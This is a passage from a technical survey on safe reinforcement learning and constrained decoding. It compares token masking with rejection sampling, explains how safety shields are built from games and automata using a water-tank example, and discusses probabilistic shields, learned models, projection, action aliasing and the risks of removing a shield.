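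All these exact methods discard failed attempts, so they suit simulations and databases that can be reset, but not actions that can't be undone.

### When the odds matter for safety

If a rule captures everything that matters, the odds among permitted outputs don't affect safety. For example, when an agent may call only the two tools that identify a customer, its choice between them makes little difference.

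The odds matter when some permitted outputs are worse than others in ways the rule does not cover, as with the ban on "refund". But restoring the model's own odds does not always help, because exact sampling preserves the model's bad tendencies within the rule along with its good ones. If the reply that evaded the ban came after B instead of A, rejection would release it about 91% of the time and masking only 10%.

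Rejection is safer to the extent that an opening's rare permitted continuations resemble its usual ones. Such a resemblance seems plausible for "Good news!", since a reply that begins this way will probably promise money whether or not it uses the forbidden word. However, the experiments above measured distance from the model's distribution, not harm.

The odds also matter when people treat the frequency of outputs as evidence. A developer might ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer, or treat each answer's share as a measure of confidence. Masking can distort both. In Nie and colleagues' test, a monitoring system that counted errors from the status field would have raised about three times as many alerts as the model's own distribution implied.

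Security testing also benefits from varied outputs in realistic proportions. In fuzzing, testers look for bugs by running a program on many slightly altered versions of valid examples. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues had a model write 100 such examples for SQLite with each method, then ran the fuzzer for an hour. It reached 28.3% of the program's branches with examples generated with masking and 33.7% with examples from the best version of their Markov chain. Parys and colleagues had similar results with an XML parser, where the fuzzer reached about 7,985 lines of code with CARS and 7,115 with masking.

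### Effects on accuracy

Masking can also make answers less accurate. Parys and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct turn 1,034 questions into database queries. With masking, 52.5% of the queries returned the right result, compared to 57.6% with plain rejection and 57.8% with CARS. CARS achieved this with an average of only 1.11 attempts per query.

An analysis from October 2026 seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that masking never reduces the probability of a correct answer, provided that the prompt, the reasoning before the answer and the expected format stay the same, and the mask permits the correct answer. If Zₜ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t on the way to the correct answer, then

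probability with masking = probability without masking / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T).

Each Z is at most 1, so dividing by them cannot make a permitted output less likely than it is under unconstrained generation. The comparison with rejection is different, as the example with two openings shows.

| Correct answer | Unconstrained | Masking | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The permitted A output | 0.9% | 90% | 9.1% |
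| The permitted B output | 9% | 10% | 90.9% |

Masking beats unconstrained generation in both rows, but it does far worse than rejection if the correct answer is the B output. The theorem is therefore consistent with the database results.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their claim on eleven open-weight models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. One of these models only extracted answers from other models' reasoning. The tasks were school mathematics, problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, and joining the last letters of four or eight names. The researchers compared three kinds of constraint.

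Requiring the answer to be valid JSON helped greatly when a model otherwise ignored the format, but changed little when the model already followed it. Gemma2-9B scored 0% on school mathematics when it had to reason inside JSON without a mask, and 86.7% with format and validity constraints. Much of that gain came from strict grading, which counted even valid JSON as a failure if the model wrapped it in code formatting.

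Validity constraints added facts about the answer, such as that it must have exactly four letters. They gave the most consistent gains. The largest was 17.4 percentage points, for Llama3-8B, which rose from 53.6% to 71.0% on the four-name task. The format constraint alone had no effect there. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya". With the validity constraint, it answered "oyaa".

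Reasoning constraints forced the model to begin with "Let's think step by step". This generally helped, but it reduced Qwen3.5-4B's score on the competition problems by 6.6 points.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the loss in performance with structured output to asking for a different format, whereas earlier studies often blamed masking. With format and validity constraints in both cases, Llama3-8B scored 2.0% on the four-name task when it reasoned inside JSON and 71.0% when it reasoned freely and wrote only its answer in JSON. Qwen3-8B scored 75.6% when it reasoned inside JSON, with or without a format mask.

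The theorem doesn't apply if the mask excludes the answer the model would naturally give. In a small experiment, the researchers asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. The researchers considered this promising for filtering prohibited content, since the models still classified most reviews correctly. But the drop also shows that banning a model's preferred wording can change the meaning of its answer.

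*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) argues that masking harms code generation when three sets of programs don't match: those the model is likely to write, those the developer wants and those the constraint permits. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes reducing the mismatch by training the model to write good outputs within the grammar. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this training raised the scores of masked generation by an average of 9.8 points when the software always picked the most likely allowed token, without adding computation during generation. But the training changes the model's own odds, so it doesn't recover the distribution that rejection would have sampled from the original model.

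## Shields that block or replace unsafe actions

A text changes only when the model adds a token, so a mask can ensure that a valid completion remains possible by checking one token at a time. An agent that acts in the world has less control. Water flows, other vehicles move and wind pushes a drone off course, whatever the agent does. An action can therefore obey every rule and still lead to a situation where such changes make a violation unavoidable.

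A shield lets only safe actions through. Developers compute it from a specification and a model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such an agent will eventually try harmful actions, so it needs a shield during training as well as afterward.

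### A tank that can overflow

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. The agent controls an inflow valve that lets in 1 to 2 liters per second when open and none when closed. Between 0 and 1 liter flows out each second in either case. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. Within these rules, the agent must learn which water levels need the least energy for heating.

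Suppose the valve is closed, the tank holds 94 liters, and the agent chooses to open the valve. This breaks no rule, and the level can be at most 96 a second later. But after two seconds it may be 98, and the agent then has no safe action. Closing the valve would break the three-second rule, and leaving it open may raise the level to 100, while the specification requires it to stay below 100.

| Time since opening | Highest possible level, opened at 93 | Highest possible level, opened at 94 |
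|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 93 | 94 |
| 1 second | 95 | 96 |
| 2 seconds | 97 | 98 |
| 3 seconds | 99 | 100 |

In whole liters, the agent may open the valve only when the level is 93 or below, because up to 3 × 2 = 6 liters can flow in before it may close the valve again, and the level must not exceed 99. It may close the valve only at 4 liters or above, because up to 3 liters can flow out before it may open the valve again.

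A checker that considered only the next second would let the agent open the valve at 94 and would find the problem at 98, when it was too late. The simplest runtime monitors would halt the agent at that point, but this would not stop the water.

### From the rules to a game

The construction starts with the specification, which Alshiekh and colleagues write in linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences. The tank needs only two of its operators. G means "at every step", and X means "at the next step". Three of the four rules are:

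- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

Under the third rule, if the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it must stay closed for two more steps. The fourth rule is the same with "open" and "closed" swapped.

An algorithm turns these formulas into a safety automaton, which reads the water level and the valve setting once a second. Its state records the current setting and whether the agent may change it yet. If the trace breaks a rule, the automaton moves to an error state.

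A second automaton, the abstraction, describes what the tank can do. For example, if the level is 50 liters, the next level can be anything from 50 to 52 with the valve open, and 49 or 50 with it closed. The abstraction contains no probabilities and omits the heater, which doesn't affect the water level. It must include all behavior that occurs in the real tank, but it may also include behavior that never does.

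The two automata together form a game between the agent and the environment. Each position combines a state of the specification with a state of the abstraction, and the tank's game has 602 positions. In each round, the environment picks an observation that the abstraction allows, and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the specification reaches its error state. A strategy that wins against the worst possible environment is safe whatever the water does.

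The winning region is the set of positions from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to compute it by working backward:

1. Mark every position in which a rule has been broken.
2. Mark every position in which, for each action the agent could take, the environment has a move that leads to a marked position.
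3. Repeat the second step until it marks nothing new. The unmarked positions are the winning region.

For the tank, the algorithm first marks the positions with 100 liters. It then marks those with 98 or 99 liters in which the valve must stay open for another second, and then those with 96 liters or more in which it must stay open for another two seconds. It does not mark the position with 94 liters and a closed valve, because the agent can leave the valve closed. A masking engine uses a similar backward search, but without an opponent, to find which beginnings can still be completed.

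The shield follows directly from the winning region, W. If g is the current position, l is the observation and δ(g, l, a) is the position after action a, the safe actions are

safe(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) is in W}.

At 94 liters with the valve closed, this set contains "close" but not "open". The computation took less than a second for the tank and at most two seconds for a robot on a grid and a simulated car.

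### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the agent the set of safe actions before it chooses. The agent can then pick any of them, but its learning algorithm has to accept a set that changes at every step.

A post-posed shield checks each action after the agent chooses it. If the action is in the safe set, the shield passes it on. Otherwise, the shield replaces it with a safe action that the developers fixed in advance for that position. The shield can protect an agent that nobody can retrain, and the agent needs no information about it.

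Both shields use the same winning region, so they allow the same actions. They differ when the agent's preferred action is unsafe. This doesn't matter for the tank, which has two settings and so only one alternative. But the simulated car could choose among eight headings, and a replacement fixed in advance might send it in a safe but useless direction.

Alshiekh and colleagues therefore also let the agent rank its preferred actions. The shield carries out the highest-ranked safe action, and picks one itself only if every ranked action is unsafe. If the agent ranks all its actions, the result is the same as if it had chosen its favorite from a preemptive shield's list of safe actions. Another option is projection, which means choosing the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The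 choice of replacement can also affect how well the agent learns.

### Three guarantees and their assumptions

A shield is correct if every run it allows obeys the specification. The shield meets this condition because every run starts in the winning region, every allowed action leads to another position in the region, and no position in the region breaks a rule. This guarantee does not depend on how the agent chooses actions, so it holds even for a barely trained neural network. But it assumes that the abstraction includes everything the environment can do and that the shield receives accurate observations.

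The shield must also always leave the agent at least one allowed action. Every position in the winning region has an action that keeps the agent inside the region, because otherwise the backward search would have marked that position. This assumes the run starts in the winning region, which may be impossible. If up to 2 liters a second could flow out of the tank, the level might fall even with the valve open, and the winning region would be empty. Könighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the safety requirements in such cases, if possible.

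The third guarantee is minimal interference, which means that the shield forbids an action only if it has to. After any forbidden action, the environment player could force a violation whatever the agent did next. Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which every move the abstraction allows has some chance of happening. The forbidden action would create a risk of violation there that no later choice could remove, so any shield that is correct for all environments fitting the abstraction must forbid it.

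This proof depends on what the abstraction contains, and it treats every risk as unacceptable, however small. If the real inflow never exceeded 1 liter a second, the agent could safely open the valve at 96 liters, because 96 + 3 = 99. A shield built for an inflow of up to 2 liters a second would still block it.

Minimal interference is also a weaker requirement than transparency in the theory of runtime monitors. If the agent opened the valve at 94 liters and enough water happened to flow out, the run would obey every rule. A transparent monitor would therefore have to allow it, but the shield has to decide before anyone can tell how much water will flow out.

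### Behavior missing from the abstraction

Suppose a pressure surge can raise the inflow to 3 liters a second, but the abstraction still has a maximum of 2. The shield lets the agent open the valve at 93 liters, and the tank may be full three seconds later.

The construction can make this worse. When the shield observes something that the abstraction rules out, such as a rise from 93 to 96 in one second, the game moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, where the agent has won permanently because it only has to succeed in environments that fit the abstraction. The shield then allows every action, including leaving the valve open while the tank overflows. Developers could instead treat this state as an alarm and switch to a fallback. For an agent that has left the winning region, Könighofer and colleagues give braking and landing as examples.

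The direct remedy is to include more behavior in the abstraction, but the shield then forbids more actions. Allowing for an inflow of up to 3 liters lowers the limit for opening the valve from 93 to 90. The shield may have to forbid many more actions when other things move. Jin and colleagues consider an obstacle that can move one cell per step on a grid. After three steps it could be in any of up to 25 cells, more than half the cells in the grids they used. A shield that kept the agent out of all of them would leave it little room to move.

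### Allowing a small risk

In some environments, no action is completely safe. For example, a drone may be unable to rule out a collision with another aircraft that behaves erratically. A probabilistic shield allows an action if the risk stays below a threshold ε. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

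risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that the agent could still achieve from there. If no action meets the threshold, their software allows the least risky ones. The agent can then always act, but not always within the threshold.

Könighofer and colleagues tested such shields on a simulated drone that the wind could blow off course with a probability of 5% per step. The shields limited the risk of hitting a building over the next 20 steps. The drone learned to fly all the way around a building when the threshold was zero, and to take a shorter route between buildings when it was 3% or 5%.

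These thresholds apply to each action and not to the whole run, because m(s′) is calculated on the assumption that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on. The shield uses the same assumption again at the next step. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and at every step the agent can choose between a harmless action and one with a 4% risk of a crash. The shield always allows the risky action, and an agent that takes it 20 times has a 56% chance of crashing (1 − 0.96²⁰).

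Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can both keep every agent within the threshold and avoid interfering with agents already within it. In their example, an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room offers a safe action and a disastrous one. With a threshold of 50%, an agent that would choose the disastrous action in only one of the rooms is within the threshold, but an agent that would choose it in both is not. The shield has information only about the room the agent enters, so it cannot distinguish these agents. It must either interfere with an acceptable agent or allow the unacceptable one to exceed the threshold.

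Heck and colleagues use a less permissive shield to enforce the limit over the whole run. Their shield first allows only the safest actions. It then considers choices from the agent's earlier runs one by one, and adds a choice only if the riskiest behavior it would then allow stays within the limit. In one version, the shield updates itself after each run, so it blocks a new risky choice the first time but may allow it in the next run.

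They tested this version on a simulated delivery drone that had learned to ignore safety and had a 24.0% chance of reaching a bad state, above the 20% threshold.

| Shield | Chance of reaching a bad state | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Allows only the safest actions | 0% | 20.7% |
| Limits the risk of each action separately | 24.0% | About 100% |
| Adds choices from earlier runs | 16.0% | 53.8% |

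The separate limits had no effect on this drone. But on a more cautious drone, they worked better than the new shield, allowing nearly every action at a risk of only 1.4%. The new shield also has to store past choices, which took up to about 430 megabytes in these tests.

Another solution is to make the agent commit in advance to limits on its risk of a violation. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court, 2025) obtained a strict guarantee by adding information to the state, provided that the safety-relevant probabilities are known. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to uncertain probabilities. The agent has a budget for the probability of a violation. With each action, it divides the budget among the possible next states, and the shield checks that the expected allocation does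 not exceed the remaining budget.

In the example with two rooms, the agent could assign a budget of 100% to the first room and 0% to the second, since the average is 50%. The shield would then allow the disastrous action only in the first room. This is consistent with the impossibility proof, which covers shields that use only past events and the agent's current proposal. The budget adds information about the room the agent does not enter. But the agent has to make an additional decision at every step, so developers cannot simply put this shield around an existing agent.

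### Learning the model from data

Developers often don't know the probabilities that these shields need. They can estimate them from trials, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found that shields built on simple estimates often missed the required level of safety when the number of samples was small or moderate. Their method computes an interval for each probability and assumes the worst value in it. The agent stays within its threshold if all the true probabilities lie in their intervals, which the researchers ensured with 95% confidence.

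In tests on three kinds of simulated environment, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action, these shields met their safety thresholds. With few samples, they were so restrictive that the agent earned less reward. In a version of Pacman with slippery floors, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the threshold.

No number of trials can prove that an event is impossible. If a valve has never stuck in 1,000 trials, a 95% interval of the type Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use still allows a sticking probability of up to 0.37%. They therefore assume either that developers already know which events are possible, or that every possible event has a known minimum probability. The method also needs samples of dangerous actions. A simulator can supply these safely, but then the guarantee applies to the real system only as far as the simulator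 matches it.

Developers can also wrongly conclude that a region is safe if they use the same samples to choose it and to confirm its safety. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a shield that uses one set of data to enlarge its safe region and another to certify the result.

In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) start without any model. Their software records the agent's actions and the environment's responses as a tree, in which each branch is a sequence that has occurred. It then merges points in the tree that seem to behave alike, uses the result as the abstraction and solves the safety game. It repeats this regularly as the agent learns. Merging lets the shield block an action the agent has never tried, if a similar one has led to a violation elsewhere.

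Waga and colleagues made two changes to keep the shield from blocking too much early in training. The software merges two points only if they share a long enough sequence of later events, and the shield treats unknown outcomes as safe. The second change reverses the caution of the original construction. The agent may have to break a rule before the shield can prevent similar violations, so safety is guaranteed only in the long run, once the agent has explored enough. This guarantee also requires an environment that responds the same way whenever both players make the same moves.

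The shield reduced violations during training in all seven tests, but by very different amounts. In a car-racing game, the number of training runs with undesired behavior fell by about 77%. On a grid shared with another robot, it fell from 6,996 to 5,623, or about 20%. These shields may be useful where violations do little harm, as in a simulator, but not where a single violation would be disastrous.

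### Missing and late observations

A shield needs accurate information about the environment. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep an agent out of a state marked "collision", but cannot ensure that a vision system correctly identifies an object. Simulations can hide this problem. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, a shield made sure a video game submarine surfaced before its oxygen ran out. The agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, whereas a real submarine's shield would have to rely on sensors.

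The remedy is to allow an action only if it is safe in every state that fits the observations. If the tank's gauge can be off by 2 liters either way, the agent may open the valve only at readings of 91 or below, because the true level at a reading of 91 could be as high as 93.

Delayed readings have a similar effect. Once the valve has been open for three seconds, the agent may leave it open for another second if the level is 97 liters or lower, because the level will then be at most 99. If the reading is a second old, the level may already have risen by 2 liters, so the reading must be 95 or lower.

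The agent loses part of the tank's range in both cases, and with enough uncertainty it has no safe option left. If the gauge fails completely while the valve is closed, the level might be 1 liter, where the agent must open the valve, or 94, where it must not. Computing the best strategy is generally hard, and sometimes impossible, when the agent observes only part of its environment. Könighofer and colleagues report that cautious shields, which may forbid some safe actions, are still feasible in some nontrivial cases.

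### Games too large to solve

The time needed to solve a safety game grows in proportion to the game's size, but that size grows very quickly with the number of things the shield has to track. One tank has about 600 positions, and ten tanks have about 600¹⁰, or 6 × 10²⁷. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle billions of states. Pranger and Könighofer note that their software is limited to small environments because it lists every state separately.

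Developers can leave anything irrelevant to safety out of the game, such as the temperature or the drone's destination, without weakening the guarantee. Grouping similar states also makes the game smaller, but the shield must then treat each group as if it were its worst state, so it forbids more actions.

If the ten tanks are independent, ten separate shields are enough. But if the tanks share a pipe that can supply only three open valves at once, separate shields could fail when four tanks run low together, because each shield must be able to open its valve when its tank runs low.

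Continuous positions and speeds have infinitely many values. Dividing them into a fine grid can make the game too large, while a coarse grid makes the shield more cautious. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses specifications that apply directly to continuous states and actions.

A shield can also look a fixed number of steps ahead from the agent's current position instead of solving the whole game. Heck and colleagues cite earlier work that takes this approach. This saves computation, but the shield guarantees nothing beyond its horizon. For the tank, the shield would have to look three seconds ahead, not just two, to catch the danger of opening the valve at 94 liters. A car heading for a cliff would need a longer horizon at higher speeds.

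### Getting stuck at the edge

A shield that interferes as little as possible acts only at the last moment. Jin and colleagues note that this can make an agent oscillate at the edge of the safe region. The agent moves toward the danger, the shield turns it back, and the agent tries again. The agent breaks no rules but may never finish its task.

In one test, an agent learned a path across a grid, and the researchers then blocked the path with new obstacles. Without a shield, the agent crashed. With a shield that replaced each unsafe action with "stop", it stood in front of the obstacle forever.

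The predictive shield checks whether the agent's plan will remain safe for a given number of steps, called the prediction horizon. If it won't, the software simulates possible moves from nearby positions, including the corrections the shield would make. It uses the results to update a temporary copy of the agent's estimates of how much reward each action will bring. The agent chooses its next action from these updated estimates, and the shield checks that action before the agent carries it out. The prediction therefore affects where the agent goes, but the agent's safety still depends on the ordinary shield.

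With a horizon of zero, the agent moved around more but was still caught in a loop after 30 steps. With a horizon of one, it found a way around the obstacles. Averaged over several starting points, its paths were 6.2% longer than the shortest possible, and each step took 1.15 seconds to compute. With a horizon of two, its paths were 4.6% longer than the shortest possible, and each step took 1.76 seconds.

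Prediction did not always help. In a second test, a closed gate opened at the third time step. An agent with the simple shield waited in front of the gate and took the shortest path, while an agent with the predictive shield took paths that were 5% to 6% longer. If the gate had stayed closed much longer, waiting would have been worse than going around.

The predictive shield does not keep interference to a minimum, because it can change the agent's plan while the next action is still safe. It also makes the agent occasionally choose at random, to escape loops that the horizon is too short to reveal. Jin and colleagues prove only that the agent stays safe. They argue informally that, with suitable settings, the method also finds the best safe path if obstacles don't move, the model is complete and the horizon covers everything the agent can reach. However, an agent is most likely to need a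 new plan when obstacles move, and the argument does not cover that case.

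## Masking actions versus overriding them in experiments

A preemptive shield and a post-posed shield can permit the same actions and still produce different agents. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, based on how earlier choices turned out. If a post-posed shield replaces the agent's chosen action, the algorithm learns from the outcome of an action the agent did not choose.

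### Three ways to enforce the same safe set

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts shields into three types by how they change the agent's actions. Suppose a motor accepts any force from −10 to 10, but only forces from −4 to 4 are currently safe, and the agent proposes 7.

- **Replacement** discards the proposal and executes a safe action unrelated to it. This can be a fixed fallback, such as 0, or a random force from the safe range.
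- **Projection** executes the safe action nearest to the proposal, which is 4.
- **Masking** removes unsafe options from the agent's list before it chooses. A continuous range has no list to shorten, so Krasowski and colleagues shrink the whole range to fit the safe one. Here they would multiply every proposal by 0.4, and 7 would become 2.8.

The actions an agent tries depend on the method. Projection turns every proposal above 4 into 4, so the agent tries the edge of the safe range far more often than actions inside it. Random replacement spreads the substituted actions evenly over the range, and masking preserves the agent's pattern of exploration.

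Masking and overriding also differ in the data they give the learning algorithm, which receives a record of the state, action, reward and next state after each step. When an agent picks from a masked list, the recorded action is always the one the system executed. With an override, developers have to decide what to record. They can record the proposed action with the reward that the executed action earned, and they can subtract a penalty for the override. They can instead record the executed action, which matches the reward but did not come from the agent's policy. Or they can use both the penalized proposal and the executed action.

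### A benchmark with all three methods

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks: balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that could move only in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each, and gave every method the same set of safe states.

No shielded agent broke a safety rule, while the unshielded agents kept breaking them even after their performance leveled off. On the quadrotor task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward than projection or masking, averaged over the five algorithms.

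Penalizing each override gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides with both replacement and projection, and the agents outperformed the average unshielded agent. Recording the executed action improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement. This is probably because a random replacement is usually further from what the agent would have done, and some algorithms assume that every action they learn from came from the current policy.

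The ranking is weaker evidence about masking than about the other two methods. The researchers' way of shrinking a continuous range requires the safe range to have the same center as the full one. If forces from −2 to 8 were safe, the mask would allow only −2 to 2. This mask worked well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor. Masking a list of separate actions does not have this limitation, and Krasowski and colleagues found it easy to implement and effective.

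The intervention rate was also measured differently for masking. For replacement and projection, it was the share of steps in which the shield changed the action. For masking, it compared the average size of the safe action set during a run with the set's size when the system was in balance. This measures how much choice the agent had, not how often it would have chosen an unsafe action. The finding that replacement relied less on its safety mechanism therefore holds against projection, but not clearly against masking.

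### Shielding during training or only afterward

An experiment in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) seems to favor masking. It used systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes, such as a bouncing ball. The researchers estimated the safe set from simulations, so its safety was statistical rather than proved. Some agents chose only among safe actions throughout training. Others trained without a shield, and the researchers added one afterward to correct unsafe choices.

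Overall, the agents shielded during training did better. The table shows the results for a simulated car that had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. A lower cost is better.

| When the shield was active | How it chose a replacement | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training and afterward | No replacement needed | 6,912 | Not applicable |
| Only afterward | At random among safe actions | 11,371 | 13.50 |
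| Only afterward | To minimize interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Only afterward | To minimize cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Only afterward | By the agent's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |

Even the best choice of replacements recovered little of the difference. Brorholt and colleagues explain that an agent trained without a shield may have learned a strategy that depends on unsafe actions. Correcting these actions one at a time makes the strategy safe but doesn't make it perform well. Jin and colleagues' agent, which stood in front of an obstacle forever, had the same problem.

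Krasowski and colleagues kept every shield active during training and varied only its form. Brorholt and colleagues varied both form and timing, comparing a mask during training with an override added later. They had no group that trained behind an override, so their result does not show that masking caused the improvement. Both studies are consistent with the view that an agent should train with its shield, whichever form the shield takes.

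Later theory supports this view. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent whose actions all pass through the same safety filter in training and deployment can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind, even if it has no information about the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies the same principle to robots. Because the robot's policy is trained with the overrides, it learns strategies that avoid unnecessary ones.

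The 2025 proof concerns performance in the limit of unlimited training, however. A real training run can stall long before that.

### Action aliasing

One cause of stalling is action aliasing, in which a shield turns several unsafe proposals into the same safe action. In the motor example, suppose the best force is 3 and an executed force f earns a reward of −(f − 3)². The last column shows this reward minus a penalty of 0.1 times the squared distance between the proposed and executed forces.

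| Proposed force | Force after projection | Reward | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | −1 | −1.1 |
| 7 | 4 | −1 | −1.9 |
| 9 | 4 | −1 | −3.5 |

Without the penalty, proposals of 5, 7 and 9 all earn the same reward, so the learner gets no signal about which way to move. With the penalty, proposals closer to 4 earn more, and from there the ordinary reward leads the agent to 3. When an action has several components, such as the thrust and tilt of a drone, the learner loses the signal only in the direction that projection moves the action. Replacement has a similar problem, because a fixed fallback gives every unsafe proposal the same result, and a random one gives them all the same average result.

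Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, analyzed two ways to train with projection. Developers can treat projection as part of the environment. The algorithm then relies on a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward an action will bring, and a perfect critic would give proposals of 5, 7 and 9 the same value. Alternatively, developers can treat projection as the last step of the policy and calculate how the executed action changes with the proposal. For unsafe proposals in the example, the executed action doesn't change, so the signal is zero.

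The researchers expected the second approach to suffer more, because real critics are imperfect and their estimates are rarely completely flat. They tested this on a pendulum, a quadrotor, navigation around obstacles and a home energy system. With TD3, an algorithm whose policy gives one action for each state, treating projection as part of the environment worked clearly better on every task except the pendulum. Several runs with projection inside the policy never converged. With A2C, which draws actions at random and uses a critic that evaluates only states, the two approaches are mathematically identical.

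Markgraf and colleagues then tested remedies. When projection was part of the environment, they subtracted a penalty from the reward, as in the table. When it was part of the policy, they either penalized the distance between the proposed and executed actions directly during training or added another critic to predict future penalties. Both methods improved TD3 on all four tasks. The direct penalty can only move proposals as far as the edge of the safe set. It worked better for navigation, where the shortest safe path runs close to obstacles, while the extra critic worked better on the other tasks. On each task, at least one of the two methods matched or beat the ordinary reward penalty, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

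Penalties can also hurt performance, as every remedy did slightly with A2C on the navigation task. Krasowski and colleagues' tasks rewarded staying near a balanced position, which was also safe, so the penalty and the reward encouraged much the same behavior. Their result may not carry over to tasks where the best actions are close to dangerous ones.

### A mask that preserves the signal

Aliasing is especially serious for algorithms that learn from a differentiable simulator, which calculates exactly how a small change in an action would change the reward. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) compares projection with a ray mask, which moves every action toward the center of the safe set. In the motor example, the ray mask turns 5, 7 and 9 into 2, 2.8 and 3.6. Different proposals still have different results, so the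 learner still gets a signal, but it is only 0.4 times as strong. The mask also changes proposals that were already safe, so the agent has to propose 7.5 to get a force of 3.

The table gives their results for SHAC, an algorithm that learns from such a simulator. Higher returns are better, and the averages leave out runs that failed to converge.

| Measure | No shield | Projection | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
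| Pendulum: runs that failed to converge | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Quadrotor: average return | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| Energy system: average return | −114,164 | −89,167 | −8,793 |

On the pendulum, the action is a single number, so projection can eliminate the signal. With a penalty on the distance between proposed and executed actions, projection performed about as well as training without a shield, but one pendulum run in ten still failed.

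On the energy system, the ray mask did worse than projection with PPO, which estimates the effect of actions from samples. The average return was −339,006 with the ray mask and −2,293 with projection, although three of the ten projection runs failed to converge. Walter and colleagues attribute the poor result to the weaker signal. The ray mask was also slower. In a timing test with SHAC on the pendulum, training took 9.9 times as long with the ray mask as without a shield, compared to 5.1 times with projection.

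### When most actions are forbidden

Masking has a clearer advantage when only a few of the available actions are permitted. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game. At each step, the agent had to choose a square containing a unit it could command. On a 24-by-24 map, usually only 2 of the 576 squares were valid.

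With a mask on these choices, the agents reached an average return of 40 on all four map sizes. Other agents could choose any square. Their invalid choices had no effect in the game, which resembles replacing them with "do nothing", and most versions also penalized them. The best of these agents also reached 40 on the smallest map (4 by 4 squares), but none averaged more than 1 on the three larger maps. They rarely found a valid action that earned a reward, so they had almost nothing to learn from.

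*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) identifies another problem with training without a mask. For example, an agent that often tries to open locked doors learns to avoid the action "open". Its network uses many of the same features to evaluate different rooms, so "open" also becomes less likely in rooms the agent has not visited, where the door may be unlocked. According to the analysis, this can suppress valid actions exponentially.

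In June 2026, Pranger and Könighofer published training results for shields applied as masks in two grid worlds, averaged over five runs. In one, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. With shields set to risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, it earned high rewards early in training and fell only a few times. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. In the other grid world, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded one kept getting caught and earned little.

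These results show that a mask can make training both safer and faster than training without a shield. They do not show that a mask is better than an override, because the researchers did not train agents with an override. The researchers warn, however, that overrides may bias what the agent learns.

### Removing the shield

An agent can perform well while an override corrects its actions, even though its own policy remains dangerous. In the motor example, an agent trained without a penalty may propose 7 forever while the shield executes 4. If the shield fails or someone removes it, the motor executes 7. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* cites earlier reports of policies that repeatedly attempted unsafe actions because they had no information about the filter.

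A penalty makes this less likely, since it teaches the agent to propose safe actions. The lower intervention rate in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark is evidence of this. However, they measured it with the shield in place, so it doesn't show how the agent would act in the dangerous states it might reach without the shield.

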